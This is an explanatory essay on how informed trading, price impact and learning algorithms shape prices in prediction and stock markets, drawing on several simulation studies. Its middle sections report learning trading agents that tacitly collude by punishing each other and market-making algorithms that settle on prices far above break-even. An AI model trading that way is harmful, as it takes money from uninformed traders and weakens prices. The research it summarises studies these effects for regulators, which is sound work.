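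Over five-minute intervals, the same imbalance between taker purchases and taker sales moved prices significantly more in single-name markets, even when the analysis included only the busiest ones. The effect was almost entirely permanent, which suggests that the trades carried information.

In theory, the spread should be correspondingly wider, but the difference was modest. There was no significant gap across all trades with usable quotes. Among trades within five minutes of a recorded quote, the half-spread was 0.7 cents wider in single-name markets, or 1.2 cents with busier markets weighted more heavily. The average half-spread was about 3 cents.

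That is too little to cover much informed trading. A maker who sells YES at 50 cents to someone who knows that the event will happen loses 50 cents. If 20% of takers are informed, the maker needs a half-spread of 10 cents to break even. A half-spread of 3 cents is enough only if no more than 6% are informed. Yet makers earned more than twice as much per contract in the markets with more informed trading.

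| | Single-name | Broad-based |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts on which the maker won | 63.4% | 53.9% |
| Average gain when the maker won | 16.34 cents | 24.21 cents |
| Average loss when the maker lost | 23.13 cents | 26.59 cents |
| Average profit per contract | 1.91 cents | 0.82 cents |
| Gap between the price of YES and how often YES came true | 4.5 points | 0.2 points |

These profits are before fees and assume that makers hold their positions until the event settles. Polymarket's public records suggest that they mostly do.

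The last row explains the puzzle. Takers in single-name markets bought YES on 60.9% of contracts, but only 32.5% of contracts were in markets that settled YES. Contracts priced between 40 and 50 cents paid out only 37% of the time. Bartlett and O'Hara compare the maker to an insurer that collects a small premium from optimistic takers and pays informed ones.

The maker's break-even condition is s + (1 − α)σ ≥ αℓ, where s is the spread income per contract, α the informed share of takers, σ the average overpayment by uninformed takers, and ℓ the loss on an informed trade. If a tenth of takers are informed and each costs the maker 50 cents, the maker loses an average of 5 cents per contract to them. A 3-cent half-spread leaves 2 cents uncovered, so uninformed takers have to overpay by an average of about 2.2 cents each.

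Overpayment by uninformed traders sometimes covers what makers lose to informed ones. In the Bezos market, makers lost money early on to the fraternity brothers, but optimists kept buying YES, and makers ended with a profit of $29,274. It did not cover the losses in a market on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" on an earnings call. A co-chief executive said "Warner Brothers", which did not count under the rules, and takers who realised this bought NO. Makers lost $85,407 during the call.

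The bias mostly profits makers who trade on both sides, though anyone who noticed it could sell YES in every single-name market and push the price down. Bartlett and O'Hara calculate that this would have earned $9.91 million before fees, against $4.58 million for two-sided makers. But the results of only selling YES vary more than three times as much from market to market, and the worst fifth of the markets all settled YES. Sellers of YES do worst where informed buyers are active, and two-sided makers limit that risk by also buying YES from pessimists.

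The makers' advantage also appears to be growing. In 2023 and 2024, makers won about as often as chance would predict, but by early 2026 they won 10 to 18 percentage points more often. In *Makers or Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) found some evidence that mispricing on Kalshi is shrinking, but their data end in April 2025 and they measured a different error, the overpricing of unlikely outcomes. Buyers of contracts costing under 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money.

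Makers get some warning of informed trading. Bartlett and O'Hara divided trading into blocks of $500 and measured how one-sided the previous 20 blocks had been, using only prices between 30 and 70 cents. In single-name markets, makers earned an average of $36 to $46 a block, except after the most one-sided fifth of trading, when they lost an average of $12. One-sided trading predicted nothing in broad-based markets. Heavy buying of a Bitcoin contract, for example, mostly reflects Bitcoin's recent price moves, which can reverse. A maker who watches this measure can withdraw before losing money, but takers would then have nobody to trade with.

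Uninformed traders can also lose to people who know no more than they do. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studied Polymarket contracts on whether Bitcoin would rise over five minutes. Some holders placed large Bitcoin orders in the last ten seconds to push the price their way. The paper identified 821 accounts that made $8.2 million in the affected periods, while retail traders lost $7.6 million, which paid for neither research nor convenience. The profits almost vanished after Polymarket began settling on a 60-second average price.

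### If the takers were AI agents

Optimistic human traders on Kalshi currently overpay for YES, which helps pay for informed trading. AI agents with unbiased probability estimates would not overpay. If they replaced the optimists while the informed traders stayed, σ in the break-even condition would fall to zero. With a fifth of takers informed, makers would need to more than triple their spreads, uninformed takers would leave, and the market would thin or close.

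Broad-based markets offer a partial test, because takers there are already almost unbiased. Makers still earn 0.82 cents per contract, and these markets traded about 15 times as many contracts as the single-name ones. Removing the bias doesn't empty a market in which few traders are informed. The risk of closing is greatest in markets like the one on Bezos, where informed traders would remain after the optimists had left.

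Some evidence suggests that AI traders behave more rationally than people. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) cites an experiment by Henning and colleagues in which markets of language models had much smaller price bubbles than human markets. But there are three reasons to doubt that AI agents would thin the market as much as the argument implies.

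One reply is that people will still need to trade for reasons other than information. A family that delegates its investments to an agent still has to pay tuition, so the agent will sell shares when the bill arrives, however well it reasons. This violates the first assumption of the no-trade theorem and is a strong reply for shares. It is weaker for prediction markets, where Bartlett and O'Hara think that nobody trades to hedge. That may be too strict for contracts on inflation or interest rates, which could offset a borrower's costs, but hardly anyone needs to hedge against Jeff Bezos missing the Super Bowl.

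Agents also have their own biases. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran simulated stock markets with 14 language models. The models sold winning shares too readily, held on to losing ones, and expected recent price rises to continue. Prompts that discouraged these habits made bubbles smaller, and prompts that encouraged them made bubbles larger. A customer's instructions could therefore give an agent a bias that its model lacks.

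Some models share the optimism about YES. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models overestimated the chance of YES by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points, and their errors were strongly correlated, at 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match. Makers could profit from such takers much as they do from human optimists.

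The lean varies between models, however. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-4o leaned strongly towards no and the newer GPT-5.4 leaned slightly towards yes. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that 14 of 16 models were optimistic and the other two pessimistic, and that the bias disappeared when the question stated the probability. An agent trading on Kalshi sees a market price, which is much like a stated probability, so tests that hide the price may exaggerate how much the agent would overpay.

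Agents can also lose money for other reasons. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), every model tested on 300 Kalshi questions was overconfident, and all but one gave probabilities worse than uninformed guessing. In an evaluation in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), leading models matched the market's accuracy but still failed to break even. An agent that merely agrees with the market pays the spread each time it trades. The six models that Zhang and colleagues ran on Kalshi were, in effect, paying for other traders' research.

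This may not last. Newer models may lose less, and an owner whose agent has lost a fifth of its money in two months will probably switch it off. Some people keep betting at a loss because they enjoy it, but watching an agent bet is probably less fun than betting. If so, agents' owners resemble the less tolerant half of the traders in the closure example. Bartlett and O'Hara's data can't show whether this is true, because they end in March 2026, before Robinhood connected agents to trading accounts.

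Finally, whoever runs the market can subsidize the market maker to keep it open. In the closure example with 36 informed agents, suppose the market maker holds its half-spread at $3. It loses $7 to each informed agent, or $252, and gains $3 from each uninformed trader, or $240. A subsidy of $12, about 10 cents a trade, keeps everyone in the market. Trading is worth $60 more to the 40 more tolerant traders, in total, than they pay for it, so the subsidy is worth its cost, although the money goes to the informed agents. Each additional informed agent raises the required subsidy by $7.

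Kalshi already gives designated market makers lower fees in exchange for quoting both sides, and it pays small daily rewards to other members who post useful orders. Bartlett and O'Hara consider those rewards negligible next to what optimistic takers contribute. An operator that wanted a forecast badly enough could pay more. The economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule is a formula that quotes prices automatically and caps the operator's total loss in advance. If the operator sets that cap at $693 for a yes-or-no question, it will pay at most $693 for the forecast, however many informed agents arrive.

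## Price impact and how informed agents hide their orders

So far, each informed trader has traded one share and only had to decide whether to buy or sell. An agent that knows a $100 share is worth $110 would rather buy a thousand. But heavy buying is evidence of good news, so the market maker raises the price, and the agent pays more for every share.

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) works out how large an informed trader's order should be. The standard measure of price impact, Kyle's lambda (λ), is named after this model. It is the number of dollars that each extra share bought adds to the price.

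### How much to buy

A share's actual value, v, follows a bell curve with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation, s_v, of $10. One informed trader sees v and submits an order. Uninformed traders submit theirs at the same time, and their net purchases follow an independent bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation, s_u, of 1,000 shares. The market maker sees only the net total of all orders and fills it at a single price. Competition forces the market maker to set that price equal to the share's expected value given the total.

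Suppose the price rises by λ for each share of net buying. The uninformed orders average zero, so an informed trader who buys x shares expects to pay 100 + λx for each and to earn

x × (v − 100 − λx)

The trader's expected profit is largest when the order size is x = (v − 100) / (2λ). This order is proportional to the trader's edge (the gap between the true value and $100) and moves the price halfway to the true value.

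The market maker now needs the λ that makes its prices right on average. Let b be the number of shares the informed trader buys per dollar of edge, so b = 1 / 2λ. With bell curves, the best estimate of the value rises in a straight line with the order total, and its slope is

λ = b s_v² / (b² s_v² + s_u²)

Solving the two equations together gives λ = s_v / (2 s_u) and b = s_u / s_v. In the example, λ is 0.005, so 1,000 shares of net buying raise the price by $5, and the informed trader buys 100 shares per dollar of edge.

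If the share is worth $110, the trader buys 1,000 shares at an average price of $105 and earns $5,000. Buying 500 or 1,500 would earn $3,750, and buying 2,000 would earn nothing. The trader's average profit over all possible share values is s_v × s_u / 2, which is also $5,000.

The informed and uninformed orders have the same variance, so when the market maker sees net buying of 1,000 shares, its best guess is that the informed trader bought 500. That trader buys 100 shares per dollar of edge, so an order of 500 suggests an edge of $5 and a share probably worth about $105. Once the price is known, the variance of the share's value falls by half, from 100 to 50.

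The market maker breaks even, so the uninformed traders lose the $5,000. A family that sells 100 shares to pay a tuition bill lowers the price by 50 cents and loses about $50.

Monteiro and Tourky (2026) proved in *The One-Period Kyle Model Has One Equilibrium* that the model allows no other outcome. They also showed that uninformed traders can lose at most $5,000 on average, whatever order rule the informed trader follows, as long as the market maker prices correctly. Both results depend on the bell curves. The paper cites earlier work by Cho and El Karoui in which the asset has only two possible values and the price is a strongly curved function of orders. A prediction market contract also has only two possible values, so no single λ describes its price impact.

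### Hiding among uninformed orders

If s_u doubles to 2,000 shares, λ halves, and the informed trader doubles its order and its profit. The price still resolves exactly half of the uncertainty, because informed trading grows to match the noise, much as it does in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. Uninformed orders hide the informed trader's order. The lecture notes *Strategic trade models of asymmetric information* conclude that someone with inside information can make more money in a widely held, frequently traded stock, as long as they are not caught.

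Copies of one AI model could make it much easier for an informed trader to hide its orders. Suppose 100 uninformed agents each place orders with a standard deviation of 100 shares. If the agents decide independently, most of their orders cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares, as in the example. If they are copies that read the same article and all place the same order, the standard deviation of the total is 10,000 shares. λ then falls to 0.0005, the informed trader earns $50,000 instead of $5,000, and each copy's average loss rises from $50 to $500. An uninformed agent that decided independently in the same market would lose only about $5 on average.

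Kyle's model assumes that uninformed orders don't respond to prices. *A Continuous-Time Kyle Model with Price-Responsive Traders* (Noh, 2026) adds traders who buy after the price rises and others who buy after it falls. The outcome stays close to Kyle's when these reactions are weak, but when they are strong, the conditions that guarantee a single stable outcome fail, and a price move can trigger orders that push the price further. The language models that Ouyang and Sui tested expected recent price rises to continue, so Kyle's assumption may fit them poorly.

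An informed trader can also hide by spreading its order over time. Kyle's full model has many rounds of trading. If trading is continuous and the same uninformed orders are spread over a whole day, the trader's best plan is to buy gradually, so that at any moment its orders are small compared with the uninformed ones. The price reaches the true value only at the close, and the expected profit is s_v × s_u, or $10,000, twice the profit from a single round.

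### Four copies with the same information

Trading slowly works only while nobody else knows the same thing. Suppose N agents all learn that the share is worth v. Each one chooses its order knowing that the others are also pushing the price up. The same steps as before give

λ = (s_v / s_u) × √N / (N + 1)

and a total profit of s_v × s_u × √N / (N + 1).

| Agents with the same information | λ | Total profit | Profit each | Uncertainty resolved |
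|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0050 | $5,000 | $5,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.0047 | $4,714 | $2,357 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.0040 | $4,000 | $1,000 | 80% |
| 9 | 0.0030 | $3,000 | $333 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.0010 | $990 | $9.90 | 99% |

If the share is worth $110, four copies buy 500 shares each, and their 2,000 shares push the price to $108 on average. Together they earn $4,000, which is $1,000 less than one agent would have earned alone, and the uninformed traders keep that $1,000.

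Adding informed agents had the opposite effect in the earlier example of a market closing, where it widened the spread until nobody traded. Each of those agents took one more share at the quoted price, whatever the others did. Here the agents compete away part of their own profit. Together, four copies buy 200 shares per dollar of edge instead of 100, so each share of net buying is weaker evidence of a high value, and the market maker moves the price less.

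Competition is stronger when trading lasts for many rounds. In *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992) found that several traders who share the same information reveal most of it very quickly. As the time between rounds approaches zero, the price reflects all of it immediately. Each trader would prefer to trade gradually, but the others would move the price while that trader waited.

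If rival funds run the same model on the same data, their shared discoveries should reach the price almost immediately and earn them very little. In practice, two agents rarely have the same signal. *Strategic Trading in Informationally Complex Environments* (Lambert, Ostrovsky and Panov, 2014) shows that the one-period model still has exactly one equilibrium with linear order and pricing rules when traders' signals overlap in almost any pattern.

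The four copies would earn more by acting as one trader. If each bought 250 shares, they would make the full $5,000, or $1,250 each. But if three of them buy 250 shares each and λ is 0.005, the fourth does best by buying 625. It then makes about $1,950, and the other three make about $780 each. Each copy has this incentive to buy more, so they can be expected to compete unless something deters them.

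### Learning traders that hold back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tests whether learning algorithms give in. Its simulated market extends Kyle's. In the main version, two learning traders trade repeatedly, each time in a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire, whose payoff both know. Uninformed traders place random orders, as in Kyle's market. Another group of investors ignores news, buying when the price is below its usual average and selling when it is above. The market maker tries both to price accurately and to avoid holding a large position, so when this group of investors is large, the price mostly reflects supply and demand rather than the market maker's estimate of the asset's value.

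Each learning trader uses Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that stores its estimates in a table. The table has 3,100 rows for situations and 15 columns for order sizes. Each situation is a combination of the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. Each cell holds an estimate of what that order earns in that situation, now and later. After every trade, the program updates the cell it used, giving 99% of the weight to the old estimate and 1% to the new result, which is the profit just made plus 95% of the best estimate for the next situation. It usually picks the order with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, less often as time goes on. The two programs cannot send each other messages, and nothing in their code refers to a rival.

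Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and stopped a session only when neither trader's strategy had changed for a million periods. They scored profits on a scale where 0 is the profit under ordinary competition and 1 is the profit of a perfect cartel. With little random trading, the average score was about 0.75.

The traders had a collusion score of 0.75, but their profits were only about 10% above the competitive level, because two competing traders already make most of what a cartel would. The effect on the price is a little larger. In such a market, two competitors would move the price about two-thirds of the way to the true value, and a cartel would move it halfway. A score of 0.75 implies that the price moves roughly 58% of the way. Across the simulations, more collusion meant less accurate prices and a market less able to absorb orders.

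The traders held back for different reasons in different markets. Where there was little random trading and many investors ignored news, the programs learned to punish each other. Dou and colleagues forced one trader to place a larger order than usual for one period, and it earned more in that period at its rival's expense. In the next period both traders ordered aggressively and earned less than usual, and then they drifted back to small orders. A small unexpected price move caused no reaction, while larger ones of quite different sizes all set off similar bursts of aggressive trading. When the researchers removed the last price from the table, so that neither program could respond to what the other had just done, the extra profit fell to zero, which is the best evidence that punishment was sustaining the collusion.

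Both programs favoured large orders early on, because these are profitable against a rival that trades at random. Against each other, the programs did badly with large orders and lowered their estimates for them until small orders looked better after a moderate price move. Small orders then led to another moderate price move, so both programs kept placing them. After a sharp price move, the estimates in the table were still higher for large orders. This had the effect of a punishment, although neither program reasoned about deterrence.

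Where random trading was heavy, the programs held back because of a learning error. The earlier example shows how this can happen. If the share is worth $110 and λ is 0.005, orders for 500 and 1,500 shares both earn $3,750 on average. But if the uninformed traders happen to buy 1,000 shares, the smaller order still earns $1,250 while the larger one loses $3,750. A program that makes this loss early rates the larger order as a bad choice and stops trying it, so it never learns that the loss was bad luck. If the uninformed traders had sold 1,000 shares instead, the larger order would have earned $11,250. The program would then overrate that order, but it would keep using it and soon correct the estimate. Only the errors caused by bad luck last, and they fall mostly on large orders. Both traders therefore end up placing small orders, which happens to benefit them both.

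In these markets, when the researchers forced one program to order more, its rival did not react, and the program went back to its earlier order size. Making the programs value future profits more strengthened collusion where they punished each other, but made almost no difference where they had learned badly. Dou and colleagues call the first case "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

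Informed traders never came to punish each other in markets close to Kyle's original model, where few investors ignore news and the market maker concentrates on pricing accurately. Traders in such a market scale their orders to the noise, so even when noise is low, they can infer little from the price about what a rival did. Dou and colleagues call attention to a paradox in a 2024 draft, which is that the traders need informative prices to monitor each other, but their collusion makes prices less informative.

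In the low-noise market, each learning trader made about 54 units of profit per period, and the investors who ignore news lost about 108. Under competition they would have lost roughly 98, so most of their loss comes from trading against better-informed agents, and collusion adds about a tenth. In the high-noise market, these investors lost about 88 and the random traders about 20. When Dou and colleagues raised the number of traders from two to nine, collusion generally weakened, though in the low-noise market the decline began only at four.

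### Would deployed agents do the same?

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because colluding means having a secret agreement, and the abstract of the paper by Dou and colleagues says there was none. Dou and colleagues define collusion by its results, requiring that profits exceed the competitive level and that each trader could gain at the others' expense by deviating. The word matters to a court, which looks for communication or shared intent in antitrust cases, but the uninformed traders lose the same amount either way. Brown's objection is stronger for the learning error, where nothing deters either trader from ordering more, than for punishment, which economists have long thought holds cartels together without contracts.

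A more serious doubt concerns how long the traders take to learn. The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade a second, around the clock, that is between eight months and nearly 1,600 years. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such systems in simulated markets before using them with real money. That answers the doubt about speed, but their two traders learned together, whereas rival funds would train separately, each against its own simulated opponents. Two programs that had each learned to punish a simulated partner might not recognise each other's signals in a real market.

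The learning error also lasts only if nobody fixes it. A fund that noticed its agent never placed large orders could test a few, find them profitable, and take profit from its rivals. In their 2023 draft, Dou and colleagues acknowledged that this kind of collusion is more likely when no trader seeks an advantage from a better algorithm. Hedge funds constantly look for such advantages. Collusion sustained by punishment is harder to break, because once both traders have learned it, neither gains by making a small change alone.

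Q-learning is much simpler than the systems that large trading firms use, but that simplicity may not exaggerate the result. The programs colluded more successfully through punishment when Dou and colleagues gave them more history to work with. The researchers call the work a proof of concept and say that tests with deep learning and realistic market data should come next. They also warn regulators that restricting the memory or complexity of trading programs could prevent punishment but worsen the learning error.

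Language-model agents differ from Q-learners in ways that could push the result in either direction. A language model can learn from textbooks, rather than from millions of trades, that a rival's large order raises the price, and it could use that knowledge to compete or to hold back. The 2023 draft also considers traders whose systems use the same foundation model and therefore share its biases. Four copies of one model with the same signal will probably choose similar orders. If the model tends to be cautious, all four will trade cautiously, without any learning or punishment, until one of their owners changes the instructions.

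### Trading ahead of large orders

An agent can also profit from knowing what another agent is about to do. Suppose a pension fund's agent has to buy 1,000 shares and splits the order into ten pieces of 100. It has no private information about the company, but the market maker can't tell, so each piece raises the price by 50 cents. The fund pays $100.50 a share for the first piece and $105 for the last, an average of $102.75.

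Another agent that knows the plan can buy 100 shares first, at $100.50. The fund's purchases then start from a higher price and cost an average of $103.25. When the fund finishes buying, the other agent sells its shares at $105. The fund has paid an extra $500, of which $450 goes to the other agent and $50 to the market maker. The other agent doesn't need an opinion on what the company is worth. It is generally illegal for a broker to do this with a client's order, but generally legal for an outsider who guesses the plan from the pattern of trades.

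Jafree, Jain and Firoozye (2025) simulated a version of this in *When AI Trading Agents Compete*. One agent executes a large order by trading about one share a second, less than 5% of the market's volume. The other, a market maker trained by reinforcement learning, receives a signal showing whether the large order is under way and whether it is a purchase or a sale.

The market maker's Sharpe ratio is its average profit relative to how much that profit varies. When the large order was a purchase, the ratio rose from 39.63 before the order to 150.43 during it. When it was a sale, the ratio fell from 38.18 to −4.96. Real funds don't have Sharpe ratios anywhere near 40, so only the direction of these changes is informative.

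Although the market maker could see the plan, it seems to have learned to hold shares more than to use the signal. Partway through training, it typically held 6 shares during large purchases, which makes sense when the price is about to rise. But it also held 4 during large sales, when it should have been selling. With more training, it held about 2 in both cases.

The large order cost less to execute when the learning market maker was present. The average price was worse than the starting price by 0.24 basis points for purchases and 2.31 for sales, compared with 7.05 and 10.36 without it. This doesn't show that revealing the plan was harmless, because an extra market maker makes any order cheaper to fill. A fairer test would run the same market maker in the same market without the signal. Jafree and colleagues did test an unaware version, but in a thinner market and against differently paced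 orders.

The unaware version of the market maker had a Sharpe ratio of 129 when it traded alone. When a large order added nearly twice the market's usual volume, the ratio fell below −90, whether the order was to buy or to sell. An order can therefore be toxic to a market maker even if the trader behind it knows nothing about the asset.

Price impact in these simulations also differs from the straight line in Kyle's model. The large order's effect on the price grew with the square root of the quantity traded so far, a pattern researchers have also found in real markets. An order four times as large therefore moves the price only twice as far, so a λ estimated from small orders would overstate the cost of a large one.

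In a real market, the hard part is finding out what another trader plans to do. Agents that trade equal amounts at regular intervals make this easy, and agents that follow fixed rules, like those on Public, are predictable to anyone who can guess the rules. A trader can also run a popular language model on the morning's news, see what it recommends, and buy before other people's agents that use the same model. If one in ten of Robinhood's 150,000 agent accounts responded to a headline by buying $200 of a small company's stock, they would buy $3 million in total, and a faster trader could predict those purchases.

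Varying the size and timing of each piece makes a single large order harder to spot. This helps less when many accounts run copies of the same model, because each account's order is already small and irregular, and the predictable part is the opinion all the copies share.

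## Quotes set by learning algorithms

Glosten and Milgrom's market maker calculates its break-even quotes from a known share of informed traders. A program that learns by trial starts without that number. It posts a price, records what the price earned, and gradually shifts towards the prices that have earned the most. It could still reach the break-even quotes, because a market maker that charges more should lose customers to a cheaper rival. *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, March 2025 version, since published in *The Review of Financial Studies*) tests whether it does.

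### Two programs and a million clients

In the simulated market, a share turns out to be worth 0 or 4 with equal probability. Clients arrive one at a time, each wanting to buy one share, and ask two market makers for a price. Each client will pay up to the share's true value plus a random personal amount with mean zero and standard deviation 5. Clients therefore buy more often when the share is worth 4, so the makers face adverse selection. The maker with the lower ask gets the sale, and makers with equal asks split it.

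The break-even ask is 2.68, because the shares that clients buy at that price are worth 2.68 on average. The makers can quote only in steps of 0.1, and under that restriction two rational makers would charge at most 2.8.

The programs are given none of this information. Each uses Q-learning, like the traders that Dou and colleagues simulated, but with a much smaller table, which stores the estimated profit per client at each of 139 prices from 1.1 to 14.9.

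Suppose a program's entry for 4.90 is 0.30. It posts 4.90 while its rival posts 5.00, the client buys, and the share turns out to be worth 4. The program has earned 0.90, so the new entry is

0.99 × 0.30 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.306

If the client had declined, the profit would have been zero and the entry would have fallen to 0.297. If the client had bought and the share had turned out to be worthless, the profit would have been 4.90 and the entry would have risen to 0.346. The other 138 entries stay the same in every case, because the program learns only about the price it posted.

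The program posts the price with the highest entry except when it experiments with a random one. It experiments on about one client in five after 20,000 clients and one in fifty after 50,000. Over a whole run, it makes about 12,500 random choices, or 90 for each price.

Colliard and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times, with a million clients per run. They gave the programs no memory of earlier prices, so neither could learn to punish the other for undercutting, as some informed traders did in Dou and colleagues' simulations. This rules out tacit collusion as an explanation for high prices.

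In all 1,000 baseline runs, the two programs ended on the same ask, and it was always above the break-even price. The ask averaged 4.97, and a separate batch of runs in the appendix gave 5.03. The average half-spread in the baseline runs was 2.97, more than four times the break-even half-spread of 0.68. The share is never worth more than 4, so no amount of informed trading could justify an ask of 4.97. Changing how fast the programs learned and how long they experimented moved the average price to between 3.86 and 5.73, still well above 2.8.

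### Why the undercutting stops

When both makers charge 5, each earns an average of 0.30 per client. A maker that cut its price to 4.90 would take every sale and earn an average of 0.59. But about 70% of clients decline at 4.90, and each time one does, a program trying that price earns nothing and lowers its estimate of what the price earns. Two-thirds of the average profit comes from the 8% of clients who buy a share that turns out to be worthless, so a program needs many tries before those rare gains outweigh the zeros.

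A pricing program learns while its rival is also changing prices, so it earns nothing from trying 4.90 if the rival is trying 4.50 at the time. When Colliard and colleagues fixed the rival's price at 5, the program usually learned to charge 4.90, although the average price took about 46,000 clients to reach that level.

At first, when prices are high, undercutting is so profitable that the programs discover it despite the noise, and prices fall for roughly the first 20,000 clients. After that, undercutting brings smaller gains and the programs experiment less often. After 50,000 clients, a program will randomly try each price fewer than two more times on average. If it still underestimates the profit from a lower price by then, it will probably continue to do so. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points to a similar flaw in Q-learning traders. They order too little even when they have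 no rival, but find the right order size once they also update their estimates for orders they didn't place.

In theory, two makers are enough to bring the price down to break-even, and adding more changes nothing. In the simulations, however, spreads kept falling gradually as the number of makers rose to ten. If five makers share the sales at a price of 5, each earns only 0.12 per client, so the gain from undercutting is easier to notice. Colliard and colleagues point out that Brogaard and Garriott found the same gradual decline when high-frequency market makers began trading Canadian stocks.

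Prices were also much more competitive when the programs kept trying random prices for 5% of clients indefinitely and weighted all past results equally. But an owner gains little by making these changes if the rival doesn't. A program that learns faster wins extra business for a while with a lower price, then its rival learns to match that price and both earn less. None of the eight alternative settings that Colliard and colleagues tested against the baseline raised a maker's profit by a statistically significant amount.

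A rival that already understands the market earns much more than a learning program. Colliard and colleagues simulated a market with whole-number prices from 2 to 8, in which rational makers would charge 3. Two learning programs settled on 4 and earned 0.1 each. The researchers then replaced one program with a dealer that knew the other's price and the average profit at every price. By always choosing the most profitable price for the next client, this dealer earned 0.5 per client and left the program with almost no sales.

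A more patient dealer earned 0.76. It usually charged 7, the price a monopolist would choose, but occasionally it matched the program at 8 and split the sale, which kept the program's estimate for 8 high. By the end, the program quoted 8 in 992 of 1,000 runs. Replacing one of two programs with this smarter competitor raised the price clients paid from 4 to 7.

Yang (2025), in *Discussion on "Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets"*, doubts for this reason that anyone would choose Q-learning in such a market. Yang also asks how fragile the results are, since such a program can get stuck at a price that is better only than nearby alternatives. Both doubts apply most strongly when someone in the market understands the environment. If nobody does, there is no patient dealer to exploit the programs, and the high prices can last.

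### When risk changes

The programs did respond to adverse selection. As a control, Colliard and colleagues ran a version in which clients were just as likely to buy at any given price, but their decisions had nothing to do with the share's value. The programs quoted wider spreads when clients were informed, and the wider spreads more than covered their losses.

The algorithms charged a larger markup over the break-even price when clients were uninformed than when they were informed. Standard theory predicts no markup in either case. Colliard and colleagues attribute the difference to noisier profits, which make it harder for the algorithms to learn that undercutting is profitable. At an ask of 4.90, the variance of a maker's profit is 2.93 with uninformed clients and 1.81 with informed ones, who buy fewer of the worthless shares that bring the maker its largest gains.

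This explanation seems incomplete, because the gain from undercutting is also larger when clients are uninformed. At a price of 5, undercutting adds 0.42 per client when clients are uninformed and 0.29 when they are informed. Divided by the standard deviation of the noise, the gain is about 0.22 with uninformed clients and 0.19 with informed ones, so noise alone would predict little difference in the markup. Colliard and colleagues acknowledge that the larger gain works against their explanation, and infer from the results that noise matters more. The markup was larger with uninformed clients at every setting they report.

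The programs also widened their spreads when clients' personal reasons for buying varied more, because profits became noisier. The break-even spread narrows in that case, since a purchase is weaker evidence that the share is valuable.

The algorithms responded to a rise in risk but not to a fall. After a million clients, Colliard and colleagues changed the gap between the share's two possible values for the next 1,000 clients. When the gap rose from 4 to 7, the average half-spread rose from about 3 to almost 4 within a few hundred clients. The half-spread didn't change when the gap fell to 1.

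This follows from how the program updates its estimates. At a price of 5, widening the gap to 7 cuts each maker's average profit from 0.30 to about 0.09. The program's estimate for 5 then falls with every client, and after 100 clients the old estimate carries only 37% of the weight. Soon a higher price has the best estimate, and the program switches to it. When the gap narrows to 1, the profit at 5 rises to about 0.40, which raises the estimate for 5, so the program keeps that price, whereas a break-even half-spread would have fallen from 0.68 to about 0.04.

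The programs also overreacted to purchases. In another version, a second client arrives before anyone learns what the share is worth. After a first purchase, the break-even ask rises from 2.8 to 3.4, but the programs raised theirs from 4.80 to 5.80. If the first client declined, the ask should have dropped noticeably, but it hardly changed. Each program had fewer chances to learn what to charge after a purchase, and it charged the highest markups in the situations it had encountered least often.

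### When one market maker knows more than its rivals

In all of these markets, the clients may know more than the market makers. One market maker can also know more than another, for instance because it has a better model for predicting orders. It can then avoid toxic orders, which tend to arrive just before the price moves against whoever fills them. Its rivals might be expected to widen their spreads if they are left with those orders.

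Oberle, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) found in a simulation that market makers' spreads don't price a rival's information (*Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information*). A hidden state switches between buying pressure and selling pressure, each lasting five steps on average. During buying pressure, about 2.5 buy orders and 0.9 sell orders arrive at each step, and the price tends to rise by 0.78. A maker that sells then has usually sold too cheaply. One maker receives a signal about the state that is right 55% to 100% of the time. The others receive no signal but can see everybody's earlier quotes. All the makers also compete with a simple background quote that fills some of the orders.

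Oberle and colleagues first calculated the exact value of the signal for a market maker whose only rival is the background quote. Over an episode of 200 steps, the maker's best possible score (trading profit minus a penalty for large holdings) is 161.54 if it always knows the state and 117.91 if it never does, so perfect information raises the score by 43.63, or 37%. A learning program reached 94% to 96% of the best possible score, which suggests that the training method works.

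They then trained three makers together, one informed and two uninformed. Each was a neural network that learned only from its own results. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| How often the signal is right | 55% | 70% | 85% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed maker's score | 46.9 | 51.6 | 66.0 | 94.5 |
| Each uninformed maker's score | 45.3 | 45.5 | 45.9 | 39.3 |
| Informed maker's spread | 2.56 | 2.54 | 2.45 | 2.29 |
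| Uninformed makers' spread | 2.62 | 2.62 | 2.61 | 2.59 |

The informed maker doubled its score and quoted more tightly, while its rivals' spreads stayed where they were. Because a weak test can miss a real change, Oberle and colleagues decided in advance to count any change smaller than half the smallest step by which a maker could move a quote as no change. The rivals' response was reliably smaller than that.

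The uninformed makers moved the centre of their quotes instead of widening the spread. A maker that normally bids 1.3 below the middle price and asks 1.3 above it can bid 1.1 below and ask 1.5 above when buying pressure seems likely. The spread is still 2.6, but the maker now buys more and sells less before the price rises. The uninformed makers could learn about the pressure only from which way the informed maker shifted its quotes, and they followed it more closely as its signal improved.

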